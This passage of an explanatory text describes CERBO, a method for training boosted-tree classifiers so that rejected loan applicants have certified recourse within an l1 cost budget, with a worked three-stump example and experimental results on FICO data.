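The same accounting can also be used to certify that a change to the input will alter the prediction. If a model rejects someone's loan application, they may want to know whether a change they could manage would get it approved. Researchers call such a change recourse. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) trains boosted trees so that many rejected people have recourse, and certifies a specific change for each person where possible. The costs of changing different features are added together, as in l1. In the main experiments, the cost of changing a feature is the number of percentiles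 the person moves on it.

Hossain and colleagues track the remaining budget on each path, as Wang and colleagues did, but also let a path test the same feature more than once. They count only the farthest move on each feature against the budget, since a single move can cross several thresholds.

A worst-case bound can't certify recourse, because the changes within the budget always include making no change, which leaves a rejected person rejected. CERBO instead picks one reachable branch of each tree in turn, keeps only the inputs that fall in all the branches chosen so far, and adds up the lowest score each tree can give within its chosen branch. If the total is positive, moving to the nearest remaining input reverses the decision within the budget.

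In the three-stump model, suppose a person is at (0.70, 0.70, 0.80) and has an l1 budget of 0.20. All three stumps output −1, so the total is −3. Getting below the first threshold uses just over 0.10 of the budget, and the second uses just over 0.05. The rest is too small for the third, which requires 0.11. The committed outputs are +1, +1 and −1, so the total is 1 and the person has certified recourse. The tree-wise worst-case bound would be −3.

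The method misses some options because an early commitment can use up budget that a better combination needs. An exact check covered 35,009 people rejected by models from several training methods. Of those rejected by CERBO's models, 79% had recourse. A search found it for 77%, and the certificate proved it for 57%. Certification took about a millisecond per person, compared with one to four seconds for the exact solver.

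Training made a large difference to how many people had recourse. On FICO, a credit dataset, with a budget of 0.1, the search found recourse for 9% of the people rejected by an ordinary XGBoost model and 91% of those rejected by CERBO's model. The XGBoost model was 72.8% accurate and CERBO's was 71.9% accurate. The certificate concerns only the model's decision, and a change that gets a loan approved does not necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay it.
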